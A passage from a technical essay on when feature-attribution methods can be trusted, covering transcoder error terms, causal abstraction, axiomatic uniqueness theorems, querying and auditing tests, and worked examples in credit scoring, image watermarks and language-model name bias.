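The error terms cause a different problem. They make the replacement reproduce the original's output exactly, but they would do the same for any substitute, even one with no units, because they make up whatever difference remains. And as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The $2\varepsilon$ bound requires agreement on the masked inputs too, so it doesn't apply.

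Without frozen attention or error terms, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model on about half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom, as the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through any error term. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because losses accumulate along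 a path, and keeping 80% at each step over an average path of 2.3 steps leaves about 60%.

Later work reports higher scores, though on different models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reaches about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement.

An error term has no incoming arrows, so any explanation that reaches one stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a scrambled request for malicious software, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The unexplained part can also be essential to the model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes related circuits built from sparse autoencoders, where removing some of the error terms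 severely disrupts the model.

Better evidence comes from changing a unit inside the original network and checking whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one unit's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first unit off. When they made the same changes in the replacement and the original, the effects one layer later were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. So although the attributions are exact for the replacement, they are only a rough guide to what the original network does several layers away.

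### When a perfect fit is no evidence

Error terms are an extreme case of an explanation flexible enough to fit anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about causal abstraction, a method that tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. Suppose the algorithm first checks whether two of its inputs are equal. A researcher looks for a map that locates the result of this check in the network's activations, then replaces it with the result from a run on different inputs. If the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm, this counts as evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

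Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions. The main two are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that some activation at each layer can produce any desired output. A complicated enough map can then recover the whole input from a layer, compute the algorithm's variable itself and, after a swap, output an activation that gives the right answer. The other three are that the set of possible inputs is countable, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order and that the network solves the task.

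The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues did learn such maps in experiments, using a task in which a language model must work out which of two people receives something. When the maps were flexible, untrained language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of the held-out tests, although they could not do the task.

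The class of maps can also change what a researcher concludes about a trained network. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps located the variables well in the early layers but much worse in the third. This difference disappeared with flexible maps.

A good fit is therefore evidence only if the method could have failed to fit. The interaction studies meet this condition when they use few coefficients, since only the full set of $2^n$ coefficients fits every function. An untrained network provides a control for maps. Linear maps pass this test on the language task, where a model with 410 million parameters came close to a perfect match only after training. But a linear map can miss information that a network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how complex a map to allow.

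## When an axiomatic result justifies trusting an attribution

Suppose a bank explains a refusal with IG scores and cites a uniqueness theorem in their support. For the theorem to give the applicant a reason to trust the scores, the bank needs four premises:

1. The network belongs to a model class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. On $\mathcal{F}$, exactly one method satisfies certain axioms.
3. Any acceptable method must satisfy those axioms throughout $\mathcal{F}$.
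4. A method that satisfies them supports the inference the user wants to make.

If all four hold, the applicant may rely on the scores for that inference.

The first three premises establish only that if any method is acceptable, it is the one that satisfies the axioms. They leave open the possibility that no method is acceptable. For example, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's axioms single out IG on ReLU networks (where IG exists), but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that on such a rich class, users can't reliably infer from IG scores whether raising a feature would raise the output.

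So premise 4 needs its own proof for a stated end-task. For additive models, the proof is short. Suppose the applicant asks how the output would change if income alone went back to its baseline value. Only income's own summand changes, so the output falls by exactly income's score, whatever the other features are. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, resetting either feature lowers the output by 1, but IG and the Shapley value both give each feature $\tfrac12$. The inference from a feature's score to the change in output is therefore valid for the additive model but not for $x_1x_2$, even though the question and the axioms are the same.

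Once someone has proved that a method's scores support an inference for a class of models, and the network belongs to that class, it doesn't matter to the justification whether the method is the only one that satisfies the axioms, because a second method with the same guarantee would be just as trustworthy.

A uniqueness result can justify trusting an attribution if the axioms state what the user wants to know. For example, an axiom might require each feature's score to equal the fall in output when that feature alone returns to its baseline value. Exactly one method satisfies this axiom on any model class, and its scores are what a user needs if they want to know the effect of resetting one feature. But interactions between features can make this method violate completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the total change in output from the baseline. For $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$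 with baseline $(0,0)$, the scores are $(1,1)$, which sum to 2, although the output rises by only 1.

### The class and the uniqueness theorem

Premise 1 is hard to establish because nobody can determine a network's class by testing finitely many inputs, and the architecture often guarantees only a very large class. The bank can always satisfy the premise by choosing a larger class, such as the piecewise linear functions, which include every ReLU network. But a larger class contains more pairs of models with the same scores and different behaviour, which makes premise 4 harder to prove.

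The bank may use one class of functions to choose an attribution method and another to justify the applicant's inference. For example, it could choose Baseline Shapley because of a theorem about all functions with bounded slopes, then prove the inference only for additive functions. This works if the network is additive. An approximately additive network can also be enough when the inference tolerates small errors, as with the $2\varepsilon$ bound for Shapley values.

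Premise 2 faces a different objection because the theorems single out a formula whose scores depend on the baseline or game. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that an attribution can depend on: how to define a feature's absence, the baseline, the path, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through a network's layers. A uniqueness theorem usually takes some of these as given.

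The user's question often determines the baseline. If someone asks why a neighbour got a loan and they didn't, the neighbour's application is the reference input. For other cases, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report their choices along with the scores.

### Are the axioms compulsory?

People can reasonably reject an axiom. Proportionality leads to IG and demand monotonicity leads to the Shapley value, but it's not obvious that every acceptable explanation must satisfy either axiom. Axioms that compare the network with functions nobody trained also need the separate defence given earlier.

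Sarpong and Commey defend axioms as facts about methods that hold regardless of dataset or architecture. They cite Krishna and colleagues' study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think that asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

This is a good reason to use axioms when comparing methods, though whether a method satisfies an axiom can depend on the model. IG, for instance, satisfies completeness only if the network is differentiable at almost every point of the path. But the defence doesn't support premise 3, because if the choice of axioms is a matter of preference, satisfying them can't be a requirement for every acceptable method. The defence doesn't support premise 4 either.

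Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such axioms meaningful sanity checks that don't establish whether an explanation is correct or useful. On this view, axioms are more useful for ruling out methods than for certifying them. Deep SHAP's scores can change when a network multiplies the same numbers in a different order, which is enough reason to distrust them as an account of the function. A method that avoids this problem may still produce scores that don't answer the user's question.

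### Do the scores support the inference?

Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a cancer study in which Liu and colleagues examined which patients clinical trials should admit. Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. But a criterion's Shapley value can also be zero because the effects of adding it in different orders cancel, so the conclusion needs a further argument that this did not happen.

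Many people who use attributions never state their inference precisely enough for anyone to prove it. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method, analyse it and test it on data where the right answer is known. They point out that a regulator looking for discrimination, a doctor checking a diagnosis and a developer removing unused inputs need different information.

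One reply is that some users have no fixed question. For example, a developer looking for bugs may only want ideas about what to examine next. Günther and colleagues accept this use of attributions because a misleading score does little harm if the developer tests the idea before acting on it.

An inference that is correct about the model may not hold in the world. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model subtracts the part of the reading due to age. SHAP then gives age a non-zero score for most patients, although age alone carries no information about the disease. They call such a feature a suppressor. The score correctly describes the model, since changing the age entry alone changes the output. But when a real patient gets older, the blood pressure reading rises too, and the two changes cancel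 in the model's output. Suppressors can occur even in linear and additive models, so choosing a favourable model class doesn't remove this problem.

### Querying the model directly

If a user can state the question exactly, running the model on new inputs may answer it without any attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test of this kind, which checks whether $p$ features, such as the pixels of a watermark, affect the output when each rises by up to $\delta$. The test assumes that the output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any one of these features.

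The user draws $n$ random settings of the features, runs the model on each, and concludes that the features matter if the output ever changes. If the features have no effect, the output never changes, so the test's specificity is 1.

Now suppose the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ at some setting. By the Lipschitz assumption, it must also change at every setting less than $\varepsilon/L$ away. Those settings form a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon/L$ inside a larger cube with sides of length $\delta$, so each random draw lands among them with probability $(2\varepsilon/L\delta)^p$. The chance that at least one draw does so is

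$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \Bigl(1 - \Bigl(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^p\Bigr)^n.$$

Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels and $L = 1$, and ask whether changes of up to 5% in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. Each draw then succeeds with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000. They report that roughly 20,000 runs give a sensitivity above 90% (the formula gives about 22,000). The same sensitivity would take five runs with one pixel and about $10^{40}$ with a hundred.

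The formula also assumes that the small cube lies entirely inside the large one. If the output changes only near a corner, where all ten pixels rise by the full 5%, just 1/1,024 of the small cube is inside, and the user needs about 22 million runs. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per pixel avoids this problem. It has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ settings, and every possible setting is within 0.0084 of one of them. An output change of 0.01 can't fall to zero within that distance, so running all the grid settings always reveals it.

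Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no querying strategy, even one that also uses gradients, can avoid an exponential number of runs. In the ten-pixel example, a test that never raises a false alarm needs at least 922 runs to reach 90% sensitivity, and this minimum doubles with each additional pixel.

This test depends on a class assumption as much as any axiomatic argument does, but the assumption is explicit in the formula, as $L$. If the true constant is 2 instead of 1, the guaranteed sensitivity of 22,000 runs falls from 90% to 0.2%. The assumption is needed only when the test finds no change in the output, because an observed change shows that the features matter, whatever class the network belongs to.

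### Disclosure and auditing

An applicant usually can't run the bank's model thousands of times. Günther and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation should come with information about the model's robustness, stability or complexity.

For example, suppose a lender accepts applications with a score above 0 and tells a refused applicant about an altered application that would score 0.3. From this alone, the applicant learns the outcome of only that altered application. If the lender also discloses that the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the applicant knows that every application less than 0.3 away from the altered one would be accepted. Günther and colleagues stress that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being informative is not enough. The applicant also has to trust the lender's figure.

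*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that it is difficult for outsiders to check explanations afterwards. The auditor in the paper receives a random sample of cases with the model's decisions and explanations, but can't choose new inputs. The paper treats each explanation as a simple rule and a region around the case within which the rule should match the model. The auditor has to estimate how many explanations have rules that fail too often within their regions.

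To check a rule, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. If a region contains one case in a million, an auditor with 10,000 cases has only about a 1% chance of seeing another case from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that in the worst case the amount of data needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of cases in the smallest region, and they give an auditing procedure that needs roughly this much.

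These regions can be extremely small. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Suppose a linear rule applies within a ball around a point on the outer sphere. Either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. That is about 1 case in 20,000 for $d = 10$ and fewer than 1 in $10^{47}$ for $d = 100$.

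SHAP falls outside this framework because its scores don't come with a region or a local rule, but it is no easier to audit. An auditor who knows the average prediction can check completeness, but a dishonest bank can pass that check with any invented scores that have the right sum.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. An auditor who can choose inputs and produce realistic cases inside a region can sample from it directly, so the region's size no longer matters.

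### An additive credit model

US lenders who refuse credit must give clear reasons or tell applicants that they may ask for them. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) finds these reasons by using Baseline Shapley with a neural network built to be monotone. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses the same method to compare a refused applicant with accepted ones. It puts the features into six groups, so an exact calculation takes $2^6 = 64$ model runs for each accepted applicant.

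Suppose the bank trained its model to be additive, so premise 1 holds by construction. Completeness, dummy and linearity allow only one list of scores for each baseline, and the argument uses only the model's own summands, so premises 2 and 3 are easy to accept. Premise 4 holds for the question of how much the applicant's total would change if one feature took its reference value.

The choice of reference still matters. Suppose the bank requires 90 points in total:

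| | Points from income | Points from payment history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Accepted applicant A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Accepted applicant B | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Compared with A, the refused applicant loses 40 points on income and 10 on history. Compared with B, the applicant loses 10 on income and 40 on history. Both sets of scores are exact, but the main reason for the refusal depends on which applicant is used for comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* averages over several accepted applicants, and points out that the Shapley formula doesn't determine how to choose them. Here, weighting A and B equally would give income and history 25 points each.

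The applicant also can't tell from the scores whether a small rise in income would help, because an additive model's income curve can go up and down. If the bank has also made the model monotone, the direction is known without the scores. More simply, the bank could publish the curve for each feature. The applicant could answer both questions from the curves, which describe the whole additive model except for a constant. The curves still don't show whether earning more would make the applicant more likely to repay.

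### An image classifier and a watermark

A developer suspects that a ReLU network has learned to recognise dogs partly by a watermark on many of the dog photos. The network is piecewise linear, and suitable axioms single out integrated gradients (IG) wherever it exists, so the developer might check whether the pixels with the largest IG scores fall on the watermark.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference in *Feature salience*. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photos and 4,800 dog photos. In the first, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a watermark. In the second, half of each had one, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. In the third, no photos had one.

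Only the first group of networks relied on the watermark as a clue. These networks ranked a random dog photo above a random cat photo 92% of the time on similar test data, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The second group scored 89% on both tests.

The attributions barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance five methods, including IG and a gradient-based version of SHAP, assigned to the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test photo explained more than 45% of the variation, while the network's training explained at most 3%. The watermark stood out even for networks trained on photos without watermarks, and the highlighted images looked much like the output of a simple edge detector.

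The scores may still be correct, since an unfamiliar watermark can affect a network's output and should then receive credit from IG. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, as people often do for such images, so two pixels that contribute $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ both count as important even though their effects cancel. The experiment is evidence against this common way of reading the scores, and signed scores might do better. But the developer wanted to know whether the network treats the watermark as a sign of a dog, and no proof connects IG scores to that question.

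The developer can more easily test for the shortcut directly, by adding the watermark to clean photos and comparing the network's dog score before and after. If the network has learned the shortcut, the watermark should tend to raise the score for photos of both cats and dogs. This test takes two runs per photo and needs no assumption about the model class, but it measures an average effect and doesn't guarantee the same result for every photo.

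Guaranteeing that the watermark pixels never matter would take far more runs, even for a network with a known Lipschitz constant. The querying test measures distance by the largest change in any pixel. With ten pixels, a network whose constant is 1 for Euclidean distance can have a constant as high as $\sqrt{10}$ under this measure. The test would then need about 2.2 billion runs instead of 22,000, and most watermarks cover many more than ten pixels.

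### Words in a language model's prompt

Suppose a company uses a language model to rate letters of recommendation and wants to know whether the applicant's name affects the rating. Attribution methods for text give a score to each token, which is a word or part of a word.

Shapley values treat each token as either present or absent, so Shapley's theorem applies whatever class the network belongs to. But someone has to decide whether an absent name means a deleted name, a mask token or a different name, and each choice defines a different game. Integrated gradients (IG) follows a straight line between token vectors, and most points on this line don't correspond to any word. Its symmetry axiom also applies to single coordinates of these vectors, while the company wants one score per word.

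Premise 4 is again the weak point. As with the clinical trials, a name can have a Shapley value of zero because its effects in different contexts cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their impossibility theorem to extend to features with more than a few discrete values, and a token can take thousands of values. Günther and colleagues proved their results for tabular data and leave text and language models to future work. So nobody has yet shown what the company could safely infer from a token's score.

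The company can swap the names and compare the ratings. Trying 50 names in each of 200 letters takes 10,000 runs. Attributions can still help the company choose what to swap, for instance by highlighting a university name that nobody had thought to test.

The Lipschitz test has no obvious equivalent here, because adding a single word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a letter. Instead, if swapping two particular names changes the rating in none of 300 randomly chosen letters, the company can be 95% confident that the swap would change fewer than 1% of ratings for similar letters. Applying this result to future letters assumes that they resemble the sample, but requires no assumptions about the functions a language model can compute.
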